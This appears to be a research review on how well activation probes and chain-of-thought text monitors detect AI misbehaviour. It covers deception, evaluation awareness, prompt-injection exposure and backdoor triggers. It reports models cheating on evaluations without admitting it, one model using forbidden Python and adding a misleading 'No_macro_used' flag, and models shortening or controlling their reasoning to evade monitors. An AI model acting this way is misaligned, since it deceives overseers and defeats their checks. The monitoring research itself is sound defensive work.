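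The most direct control is to *match the formats*. In the invented example, the developer would take equal numbers of cheating and honest traces from each benchmark, ideally from the same problems, so that recognising the benchmark wouldn't help the probe tell cheating from honesty. Matching one feature is rarely enough. When Sahoo and colleagues used only the two benchmarks with four answer options, their probe was still almost perfect, presumably because the questions differed in vocabulary and subject.

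A developer can also hold out a whole family of tasks. For instance, a probe trained on examples of hard-coded answers and early exits could be tested on examples of deleted tests, from repositories not used in training. Splitting traces at random is a much weaker test, because nearly identical runs can end up in both the training and test sets. Holding out one feature at a time can also be misleading, since the probe may rely on another feature that is the same in both sets.

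*Shuffling the labels* checks whether information has leaked from the test set. The developer assigns the training labels at random, retrains the probe and tests it on held-out traces. If the probe still does better than guessing, there has probably been a leak. This control does not detect shortcuts. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a shuffling test (p < 0.0002) because its labels were related to the activations through the benchmark.

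The last control is a *text-only classifier* trained on the same labels. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each word or short phrase is in harmful and harmless prompts. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, and mostly above 95%, so the probes' 99% did not require understanding of harm. The developer should also compare the probe with the text classifier on unfamiliar data, where their accuracy can fall by different amounts even if it was equal on familiar data.

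### From one kind of deception to another

Some of the worst transfer results come from using one deception probe for several kinds of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested Gemma 3 models on factual questions they were told to answer falsely, on role-play involving deception, and on answers that contradicted what the model otherwise appeared to believe. The probes used activations from the last token of the response, not from a reasoning trace. These are the AUCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

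| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.15 means that the probe usually scored deceptive examples lower than honest ones on the new data. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception did not help on average.

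The probe for false answers had probably learned to detect the instruction to lie. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model may have answered correctly despite this instruction. The probe detected these cases as well as it detected actual lies, with AUCs of 0.998 and 1.000. A word-frequency classifier scored below 0.5 on the same dataset, but it evidently did not receive the system prompt, where the instruction to lie would have identified the deceptive cases. Its low score therefore does not show that the activations contained information missing from the text.

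This probe also failed when the model's writing style changed. When Kumar told the model to write like a pirate, a poet or a robot, among other styles, the AUC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.49. Kumar then added examples in four styles to the training data and tested the probe on four others, where its average AUC was 0.98. This second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already reached 0.92. The paper presents the recovery as proof that varied training data solves the problem, but most of it seems to have come from the change of layer, and the added examples contributed only about 0.06. Probes on different layers can evidently perform equally well on familiar data and very differently on unfamiliar data.

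A model's activations may contain a more general sign of deception that ordinary probe training misses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components. For each component, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values and judged whether the difference looked like deception in general. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on only the highest-rated components.

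They compared this probe with an ordinary one and with one trained directly on the new kind of deception. On reports that conceal insider trading, it closed 78% of the gap between the two. For example, if the ordinary probe had scored 0.60 and the directly trained one 0.90, this probe would have scored 0.83. On sandbagging, it closed only 25% of the gap. The components that ordinary probes relied on most seemed to reflect superficial features of the training examples.

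### New languages and agent environments

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, report much better transfer. They studied agents that read emails, web pages and other material in which an attacker may have planted instructions. The probe had to detect whether the latest tool result contained such instructions, using activations from just before the agent began to respond. This tests for exposure to an attack, not misbehaviour by the agent.

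The researchers trained probes on eight combinations of task environment, attack and system prompt, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models, the largest of which was Kimi K3, AUCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose which layer to probe in each model by its score on the same test. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained in English reached an AUC of 0.940 in Chinese, and one trained in Chinese reached 0.953 in English. On two other agent benchmarks, a Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.965.

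One reason for the difference from Kumar's results may be that a planted instruction is always present in the text, whereas deception has no single visible form. The amount of training data also mattered. With few examples, the Qwen3-8B probe did much better on its training data than on new combinations, and this gap narrowed as the researchers added examples.

Dong and colleagues did not run a separate text monitor on the same test. Their closest comparison inserted a question at the start of each model's reasoning, such as whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, and measured which answer the model favoured. This required no training. On a sample of the unfamiliar combinations, the best question for each model had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 for seven of the eight models. The probes did better, but a text monitor given the same labels might have matched them. A Qwen3-8B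 probe also did about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes, so most of the signal must have been available from the text.

Very few studies measure how much performance probes and text monitors each lose on unfamiliar reasoning traces. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova and colleagues, is an exception. Its nine tasks gave mixed results. An attention probe lost less performance than GPT-5.2 in the task with the professor's hint, but a linear probe and GPT-5.2 both fell to about chance in the task with the user's opinion.

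## How does model size change the comparison?

The comparison involves the sizes of both the monitored model and the text monitor. A probe is trained on the monitored model's activations, so a developer who replaces a 7-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one has to train a new probe. The developer can keep the same text monitor, or switch to a stronger one without changing the monitored model. If a probe on a large model outperforms a small text monitor, the reason could be the large size of the monitored model or the small size of the text monitor.

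### Larger monitored models

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach repeated their StrongReject test with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1. The probes and text monitors again used a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens to predict whether the response would be safe.

Raw F1 scores are misleading here because the three models gave safe responses at very different rates. The table's baseline is the share of responses that were safe, which equals the F1 score from guessing "safe" at random that often. The best text method is the highest-scoring of GPT-4.1-nano, ModernBERT and the benchmark's evaluator.

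| | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline F1 | 27.0 | 14.0 | 44.8 |
| Probe F1 | 69.1 | 54.8 | 75.1 |
| Best text method F1 | 52.1 | 46.8 | 66.6 |
| Probe's gain over baseline | 42.1 | 40.8 | 30.3 |
| Best text method's gain over baseline | 25.1 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Probe PR-AUC | 73.3 | 58.6 | 83.1 |
| Best text method PR-AUC | 58.7 | 58.4 | 76.5 |

The probe had its highest F1 on the largest model, but also its smallest gain over the baseline. The high baseline on the 32B model left 55 points of room for improvement, compared with 86 on the 14B model. From the smallest model to the largest, the probe achieved 58%, 47% and 55% of the possible gain, which shows no clear trend with size. The best text method achieved 34%, 38% and 39%. The probe's lead in F1 was smaller on the two larger models (8.0 and 8.5 points) than on the smallest (17.0).

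The 14B model also had the fewest safe examples, about 1,500, compared with 2,800 for the 7B model and 4,600 for the 32B model. This shortage is unrelated to model size, and it would have hurt a trained probe more than a monitor that was not trained on this data, such as GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers also reduced every activation vector to 50 values, so a probe on a larger model could not use any finer detail its activations might contain.

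The text monitors did poorly on the 32B model, though this is not fully clear from their F1 scores alone. A monitor that always answered "safe" would have scored an F1 of about 62, well above GPT-4.1-nano's 51.6 and ModernBERT's 42.1. ModernBERT's precision-recall AUC was 45.0, about the same as guessing. Only the benchmark's own evaluator was competitive with the probe at this size.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo et al., 2025), a study of deception, found a clearer effect of size, though mostly among small models. Models argued for correct or incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics and nutrition, and a linear probe was trained on the last token of each argument to detect the deceptive ones. The probe therefore monitored persuasive text, not a chain of thought. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, it did no better than chance. Its best accuracy was about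 80% on both the 7B and 14B versions, and about 90% on a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

Larger models also followed the instruction to deceive more reliably. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14B model's. If these percentages cover only the arguments that were meant to deceive, and the researchers' filtering removed none of the failures, a perfect probe would match the labels 83% of the time on the small model and 90% on the large one. This assumes equal numbers of deceptive and honest arguments. Wrong labels could explain some of the difference between the models, but not why the small model's probe was no better than chance. The small model may also have often been unable to identify the wrong answer, in which case there was no deception to detect.

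Boxo and colleagues also removed the direction that each probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3B model and nearly 100 in the 14B model. Larger models may represent deception more redundantly, but their activation vectors are also longer, so more directions are available to a probe.

Among medium-sized models, training the monitor made much more difference than model size. Oldfield and colleagues tested Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 and 31 billion. The trained monitors all had AUCs of at least 0.96, which differed by only 0.01 within each family. Without training, the AUCs were 0.64 and 0.65 for Qwen and 0.71 and 0.80 for Gemma. Using the original computations instead of the best of the altered runs also raised the AUC by only about 0.01 at every size. However,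 scores this close to 1 leave little room for improvement, so a harder task might still show an effect of size.

### Does a larger model write down less?

The size of the monitored model also affects the text monitor, because it affects what the model writes. A larger model does more computation per token, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in its chain of thought. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a direct test. OpenAI pretrained a family of models over a hundredfold range of compute, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that performed equally well on standard benchmarks.

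The monitorability score came from a suite of 13 evaluations and used the same formula as Ivanova and colleagues' main score. A small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly, even when the two were about equally capable. A developer could therefore deploy the smaller model and accept the extra compute for reasoning and perhaps a slight loss of capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

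This is the best evidence on how model size affects CoT monitoring, but OpenAI trained each model only once. One medium-sized model was far from the trend, possibly by chance. The capability benchmarks also resembled the training tasks, so models that appear equally capable might differ on unfamiliar tasks.

Reasoning length also matters within a single model. OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Asking a model about its behaviour after it had answered also helped, mostly because of its new chain of thought and less because of its reply. But Chan and colleagues found that their text classifiers got slightly worse as chains of thought grew longer, while the probe's F1 stayed around 70. Their small classifiers may have struggled with long text, whereas OpenAI used capable language models. Refusing a harmful request also needs little reasoning, so a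 longer chain may add text without adding much evidence.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested whether models follow deliberate changes to their written steps. On problems that needed at least four dependent steps, larger models followed the changes more consistently, up to the largest size tested (14 billion parameters), and almost never silently corrected them. On two-step problems, larger models were increasingly able to answer without the chain of thought, so their reliance on it should eventually fall. A larger model's chain of thought can therefore be a better guide to its behaviour on hard tasks but a worse one on easy tasks. More tasks become easy as models improve, and GPT-6 Astra can already solve fairly difficult problems without writing any steps.

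Measurement errors can also make a model appear harder to monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects such an error in OpenAI's tests with hints and similar interventions. For each problem, OpenAI collects 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without. Its original method kept every problem where the intervention seemed to make the target behaviour more common. But an intervention with no effect will seem to do this in nearly half of problems by chance. The monitor's score then falls because it fails to find an influence that does not exist.

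The new method uses 18 responses from each group to check that the effect is larger than chance would normally produce, and calculates the score from the other 12. In the sandbagging evaluation, monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run, but with the new method, too few problems showed a real effect after about step 600 to give a reliable score. A comparison of model sizes could go wrong in the same way. If larger models follow hints less often, a larger share of their apparent cases of following hints will be due to chance, and they will seem harder to monitor than they are.

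### A larger text monitor

OpenAI also varied the text monitor while keeping the monitored model, GPT-5 Thinking, the same. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors did better when they reasoned for longer. In a separate test on o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more when it could read the chain of thought than when it had only the actions and answer. A developer can therefore improve a CoT monitor by using more compute on each trace, which isn't possible with a trained probe because it does the same calculation every time.

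A capable monitor can also fill in steps that the monitored model leaves out. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this can still follow the working. As monitored models skip larger steps, a monitor will presumably need to know more to follow their reasoning, so a small monitor that works well today may not work on the next model.

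Chan and colleagues tested stronger text monitors on too few examples to show how much monitor strength matters. On the 60 chains of thought from their study with students, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both had lower F1 scores than the probe, but a set that small could easily have hidden a substantial improvement over GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano was the only prompted language model in the main comparison of the 7B, 14B and 32B models, so the probe's lead there is over a small monitor. The deception study by Boxo and colleagues suggests that the monitor's size could be important. GPT-4o was at least 10 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini in most of their tests, although the gap was smaller on arguments written by reasoning models.

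The Gemini monitors that Kramár and colleagues ran on user prompts seem to be an exception to the rule that larger models make better monitors. The weighted error was 3.71% for Flash Lite, the smallest model, 2.04% for Flash, and 2.21% for Pro, the largest.

Flash's small lead over Pro depends on the weight given to missed attacks. With the lighter weight used in the paper's earlier draft, larger models ranked higher. Flash Lite both missed more short attacks than Flash and flagged more harmless security questions (25.5%, compared with 14.1%), so it was probably a weaker monitor, not just one with a different trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

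The prompt also affects the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Among the prompts that Kramár and colleagues tried, those that missed fewer attacks generally raised more false alarms. Pro flagged less than Flash, but a different prompt might have brought it closer to Flash's balance. The researchers also set Pro to its minimum amount of reasoning, 128 tokens, which it often exceeded. More reasoning might still have improved its results, as it did for OpenAI's monitors.

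### The missing experiment

Each of these studies leaves out part of the comparison. OpenAI varied the size of both the monitored model and the monitor, but its published results do not include probes. Kramár and colleagues varied the text monitor and its prompt, but used their cyberattack probes on only one monitored model. Chan and colleagues trained probes on models of three sizes, but did not try stronger text monitors at each size. *Catching rationalization in the act* uses GPT-5-nano to monitor all three of its models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters.

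The gap in evidence is widest for frontier models, because outsiders cannot read their activations. OpenAI has added monitorability results to its system cards for models from o3 to GPT-5.4, but these results are for text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-397B, but did not let their text monitors read the reasoning. It is therefore unknown whether probes on frontier models perform better or worse relative to strong CoT monitors as the models grow.

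Researchers could begin to answer this with one family of open-weight reasoning models, such as Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They would run each model on the same tasks at two reasoning lengths to separate the effect of size from that of length. Three text monitors of different sizes would read every trace, once with a fixed prompt and once with a prompt optimised for that monitor and the model it monitors. This would give 36 text-monitor results to compare with 6 probe results. The researchers would use the same labelled traces to train the probes and optimise the prompts.

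Here is part of such a grid with invented results, showing recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Monitored model | Probe | Small monitor, fixed prompt | Small monitor, optimised prompt | Large monitor, fixed prompt | Large monitor, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60% | 45% | 52% | 58% | 66% |
| 32B | 70% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 71% |

A study that used only the small monitor with a fixed prompt would report that the probe's lead doubled from 15 to 30 points. But the large monitor with an optimised prompt would still catch more misbehaviour than the probe at both sizes, though its lead would shrink from 6 points to 1.

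The tasks would need labels that do not depend on the chain of thought, such as hidden tests for reward hacking. The researchers would also need the same share of bad traces at every model size, to avoid the shifting baseline in Chan and colleagues' results. If there were 400 bad traces per size, each from a different task, and the probe and text monitor disagreed on 30% of them, the margin of error on a change in the probe's lead would be 7 or 8 points. A sample of that size could detect the change from 15 to 30 in the example, but not the change from −6 to −1.

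A surrogate probe, built on the same open-weight model for all the traces, would help explain any improvement in the ordinary probes as the monitored models grew. If the surrogate improved as much as they did, the larger models' text would probably contain more evidence of misbehaviour, which a better text monitor might also be able to use. If only the ordinary probes improved, the useful information would more likely be in the monitored models' own activations.

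A frontier developer would have to run the largest part of the grid itself. OpenAI notes that its evaluations could also test monitors based on a model's internals, and it has released most of the datasets. The models from its pretraining experiment would be especially suitable because they share the same reinforcement-learning data and cover a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. OpenAI could publish recall for both the probes and its text monitors without releasing the activations.

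## What can a probe detect when the written reasoning omits the evidence?

A probe can add the most on runs where the model writes nothing that even a strong text monitor would flag. Such runs are probably becoming more common, because recent models can leave more out of their chain of thought than earlier ones. Methods that read activations have recovered some of what models left out, but they did poorly on a model that researchers built to test them.

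### How much models can leave out

OpenAI uses more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well models follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as instructions to avoid certain words, change the writing style or insert a phrase. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models from several companies scored between 0.1% and about 15.4% in March 2026. At that time, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave a much higher figure for that model, according to Financial Express. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

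A model that can control its wording may still be unable to hide a plan. For example, it could obey an instruction to avoid the word "test" and still write that it will return 22 because the checker expects it. AISI's version of the experiment is closer to a test of hiding, because models had to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网.

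A long reasoning trace should be harder to control than a short one, because a single lapse may be enough for a monitor. If a model follows such an instruction through 60.9% of 1,000-token stretches and its lapses are independent, it would get through 10,000 tokens without a lapse only 0.7% of the time. Real lapses probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher, but it should still fall as traces get longer.

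A model that can solve a problem without writing any steps has less written reasoning to control. AISI's mathematics tests measure this ability, and GPT-6 Astra far outperformed earlier models on them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Pachocki and colleagues identified some of the causes. Base models that predict text better and models with certain architectural changes can do more unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. Developers do most of these things to improve their models, so the trend is unlikely to reverse by itself.

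OpenAI points out that most of the evidence that GPT-6 Astra can evade CoT monitors comes from tests that instructed it to do so. But in one evaluation, just telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to a system card passage quoted by Gizmodo.

Models may also write little for ordinary reasons. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that five leading models each completed 475 cybersecurity test runs, and all five cheated in some of them. The models looked up answers online or worked around network restrictions, often without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. Some wrote hardly any reasoning at the step that AISI flagged, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive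 anyone. Searching for an answer takes little planning, so a model may not need to write about it first. A probe on reasoning tokens would have almost nothing to score at such a step, so it would have to score the tool call instead. The activations there also reflect the command itself, which any action-only monitor can read.

Training a model against a probe or a text monitor can make that monitor less effective. However, *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that probes kept high recall on models that had learned to fool a text monitor.

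### When a missing mention is not missing evidence

It is difficult to count the runs in which the text lacks evidence. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 1,236 of the 10,506 hint-influenced cases. The share was 2.4% when a professor suggested the answer, about 17% when the model received leaked information, and 38% when the hint was a visual pattern.

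These figures come from a keyword search, so they could be too high or too low. The search would miss a reference to the professor worded as "the person asking seems knowledgeable", and it would count an unrelated use of the word "pattern" as acknowledging the visual hint.

In some of the silent cases, the hint may also not have influenced the model. The study describes a case as influenced if the model chose the hinted wrong answer instead of the correct one. If that was the only condition, some matches would be coincidences. Suppose the models would have answered 20% of the questions incorrectly without a hint, and a third of those errors were the hinted option. About 2,300 of the study's roughly 35,000 responses would then match by chance, nearly twice the number of silent cases.

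A hint can also affect the written steps without appearing in them, according to a 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava described in Exame. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed because they did not mention the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. A text monitor might detect the hint's influence if, for instance, the reasoning suddenly dismisses a strong option for a weak reason. The best test cases for a probe are therefore those that a capable text monitor misses, which may be far fewer than those in which no keyword refers to the hint.

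### Unstated awareness of a test

Evaluation awareness is hard to monitor through text for a similar reason. If a model stops writing that it may be in a test, it may be recognising fewer tests or just mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI comparison that points to the second explanation. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been in an evaluation, the model identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. But a model that recognises a test when asked may not have recognised it during the task.

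Anthropic has tried to settle this by reading activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate an activation vector into English. One network writes a description of the vector, and a second network tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both networks to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Unlike a probe, an NLA needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour, so it could reveal something that nobody was looking for.

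In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, but did not write that the situation might be a test. The NLA descriptions included the phrase "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In ten of 16 evaluations, the NLAs detected test recognition more than 5% of the time, while the rate of written recognition stayed near zero in most of the 16. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how often NLAs also detect test recognition in ordinary conversations.

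In a case closer to misbehaviour, Claude Mythos Preview used Python even though the system prompt prohibited macros and Python scripts, and it added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Its chain of thought did not mention anyone checking the work, but the NLA descriptions mentioned a "compliance marker" meant for potential checkers. Although the descriptions suggest a motive that the reasoning omitted, the NLA was not needed to detect the violation, because a monitor reading the code could have detected both the forbidden script and the misleading variable.

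NLA descriptions also contain many errors. They get the general topic right about 64% of the time, but specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. NLAs are trained to produce descriptions that help reconstruct the vector, which does not guarantee that each phrase is true. Anthropic therefore needs to confirm the descriptions by other means, as it did in one case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLAs indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that the training data paired English prompts with foreign-language answers, and later found such data.

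NLAs currently seem more useful for investigating a model than for monitoring every run. In an auditing benchmark, agents with NLAs identified the cause of a model's planted flaw in 12% of runs, while agents that relied on conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. The method also takes a lot of compute and reads only one layer at a time.

### A model built to provide the labels

Anthropic could not check directly whether Claude had recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answer whenever it recognised a test. They first trained it on 164,470 artificial documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe they are in an evaluation, and then on reasoning traces from which another model had removed any discussion of evaluations or the sign. An ordinary text monitor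 would not be able to interpret the sign, but the researchers could use it to label each run.

How often the model added the sign depended strongly on what the prompt said about testing. On HarmBench, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers when the system prompt only identified the model as one of the fictional models. This rose to 94.3% when the prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt said it was not one. On most datasets, the model nearly stopped writing that it was being tested, though it still did so on up to 20% of questions in some knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

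The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They built every method on the original Qwen model, so none was trained on what the sign meant. They built the ten probes from contrasting prompts or from reasoning in which the original model had openly recognised a test. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, and the researchers scored words related to evaluation and deployment. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, in this case whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The table gives AUCs for the best version of each method.

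| Data | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with users) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| **Median** | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these figures are probably too favourable. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the probe's median would be 0.527, close to guessing. The researchers also chose the best of 10 probes and 11 positions using the same labels they used to report the result.

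The probes scored highest just before the model began to reason, so the median of 0.661 measures what they could detect from the prompt. Further into the chain of thought, they scored near chance on WildChat and Triggers and between 0.37 and 0.65 on EvalAwareBench, so a developer who applied them to the reasoning would have detected very little.

Imperfect labels may explain part of the failure. On the four datasets in the table, the model left out the sign in 12% to 38% of answers even when the prompt said outright that it was being evaluated. A perfect detector of awareness would therefore appear to raise false alarms on those answers. The sign also correlated only moderately with the original model's written recognition of test questions (rank correlation 0.42), and was slightly less common where the original model had suspected an evaluator's intentions. The sign may be closer to a label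 for "this looks like a test question" than for evaluation awareness in general.

The extra training may also have changed the activations enough to disrupt probes built on the original model. A probe trained directly on the sign might have done better, but a developer monitoring an ordinary model would have no such sign to train it on. The result is strong evidence that probes trained on stated awareness cannot reliably detect unstated awareness. It does not show that the information was absent from the activations, and the study did not test NLAs.

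### Models that reason in vectors

A text monitor has no reasoning to read if the model reasons without words, as the continuous-thought model in *Ulterior Motives* does. That model is a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on short stories about moral choices, such as whether to repay a friend's loan. Two artificial trigger tokens controlled its behaviour. The first was meant to make the reasoning immoral while leaving the answer moral, and adding the second made the answer immoral too.

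The triggers mostly worked. The model gave moral answers in 94.2% of cases with no trigger, 91.7% with only the first, 93.8% with only the second, and 12.4% with both. A separate linear probe for each of the six reasoning vectors learned to distinguish cases with both triggers from cases with only the second. Each probe was then tested on whether it could also distinguish cases with only the first trigger from cases with none, even though the answers in both groups were nearly always moral.

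| Reasoning vector | Misaligned cases flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless cases flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 887 | 94 |
| 2 | 839 | 92 |
| 3 | 774 | 91 |
| 4 | 702 | 90 |
| 5 | 631 | 86 |
| 6 | 563 | 83 |

Recall fell from 89% to 56% between the first vector and the last, while the false positive rate stayed at 8% or 9%. This fits the paper's account of a plan that the model forms early and then suppresses. The size of the decline is uncertain because accuracy for the last vector is 74.0% when calculated from these counts but 58.3% in the main results.

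The probes may also have detected the trigger itself. The first trigger was present in every misaligned case and absent from every harmless one, in both training and testing. Leaving the second trigger out of the test kept the probes from relying on it, but they could still have relied on the first. A fading trace of the trigger could produce the same decline as a suppressed plan. Researchers could check this by training the model with an extra token that appears in the same place but doesn't affect the reasoning, then seeing whether the probes flag it.

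Current reasoning models still write a chain of thought, but they may be moving some way toward reasoning without one. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which the activations pass through some layers several times. If so, the model could do more computation before writing each token. A developer could still train probes on it, but the results from GPT-2 are weak evidence of how well they would work.

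### What a probe's lead proves

Suppose that in the coding run, the model writes only that "the second case needs special handling" before it adds the if-statement. The text monitor passes the run and the probe flags it. It is tempting to conclude that the activations contained a plan the model had concealed, but there are other explanations:

- The probe may be reassessing *visible actions*. As the model processes its own code, its activations may reflect that the returned value matches the test file. A better text monitor could find the same match.
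- The probe may have learned from *wording* that the text monitor ignored. If "special handling" was common in the cheating traces used for training, the phrase alone could raise the score.
- The text monitor may have believed a false justification, as could have happened when its misses rose from 19% to 51% in AISI's simulation. The probe's lead would then come from the monitor's mistake.

Which explanation is right matters for deciding what to build next, though it may not matter to a developer who only wants to catch this run. If the lead comes from wording, a trained text classifier could match the probe, and both would probably get worse as models write less. If it comes from computation that the model never writes down, the probe would become more valuable.

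The first control is a text classifier given the same labels and context as the probe. Li and colleagues added a second control by having their DeepSeek model process security analyses written by a larger DeepSeek model as well as its own. The probes' advantage over text classifiers was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on the larger model's. The content of the text therefore explains the probes' success better than anything specific to how the model produced it. A surrogate probe can also serve as this second control.

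Scoring the run before the if-statement would rule out that the probe is reassessing that code. The text classifier should stop at the same point, because the request or earlier steps may already make cheating likely. The cleanest control keeps the text identical and varies only the model's internal state, as Oldfield and colleagues did with their random vector. This is hard to do for real misbehaviour, because the developer does not know in advance which internal state to change.

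Intervening on the activations tests whether the information a probe detects affects what the model does. When Li and colleagues removed their probe's direction, the model stopped identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases where it had done so before. Removing random directions had this effect less often (p = 0.034). But a direction can affect behaviour and still be useless for detection. When Donnelly and colleagues used one of their probes' directions to push the activations towards evaluation, the share of WildChat answers with the sign rose from 14.8% to 37.5%. Pushing the activations towards deployment lowered the share to 0.9%. As a detector on the same dataset, that probe had an AUC of 0.477, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

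This invented example shows how the controls could separate a probe's lead into parts. Reviewers have confirmed 200 runs in which the model cheated without admitting it in the chain of thought, and every monitor has a false positive rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Evidence it receives | Runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted text monitor | Full transcript | 60 |
| Text classifier trained on the probe's labels | Full transcript | 100 |
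| Surrogate probe | Full transcript | 115 |
| Probe on the monitored model | The model's own activations | 130 |

The probe catches 70 more runs than the prompted monitor, but methods that read only the transcript account for 55 of those 70. The remaining 15 could reflect something the monitored model computed but did not write, or the surrogate may be a weaker model. The case that the probe detects unwritten information would be much stronger if, with runs cut off before the first suspicious edit, the probe still caught about 130 and the text-based methods dropped well below 100.

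## What does each monitor cost, and how can the two be combined?

A probe that catches no more misbehaviour than a text monitor may still be worth using, because it costs thousands of times less to run. Developers have mostly used probes to decide which conversations a text monitor should read. Nearly all the published cost figures come from systems that check users' requests and models' replies for dangerous content, so the savings on reasoning traces could differ.

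### Why a probe is cheap

The monitored model already computes its activations to choose its next token, so the probe adds only the calculation w·x and a rule for combining the scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate the compute needed for a linear probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token.

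A text monitor passes every token of the trace through its own network, which takes about two operations per parameter. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model, that is about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. A probe on a single layer would need about 8,000, a million times fewer than the text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues also put the reduction in computation from their single-layer probe at about a factor of a million.

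Developers care about how much a monitor adds to the cost of running the model it monitors. Kramár and colleagues point out that a text monitor as large as that model could double the cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the smaller text classifiers that Anthropic built to block requests for help with weapons added 23.7%. A monitor that writes its own reasoning costs more because it generates text as well as reading it.

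Text monitoring can take even more compute when the model is an agent. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each, and the monitor rereads the whole run so far after every step. The monitor would process 210,000 tokens for a 20,000-token run, unless the developer saves its intermediate calculations between steps. A probe processes each token once. Its score is ready as soon as the model has written the token, so the probe can stop a command without making the agent wait for a second model.

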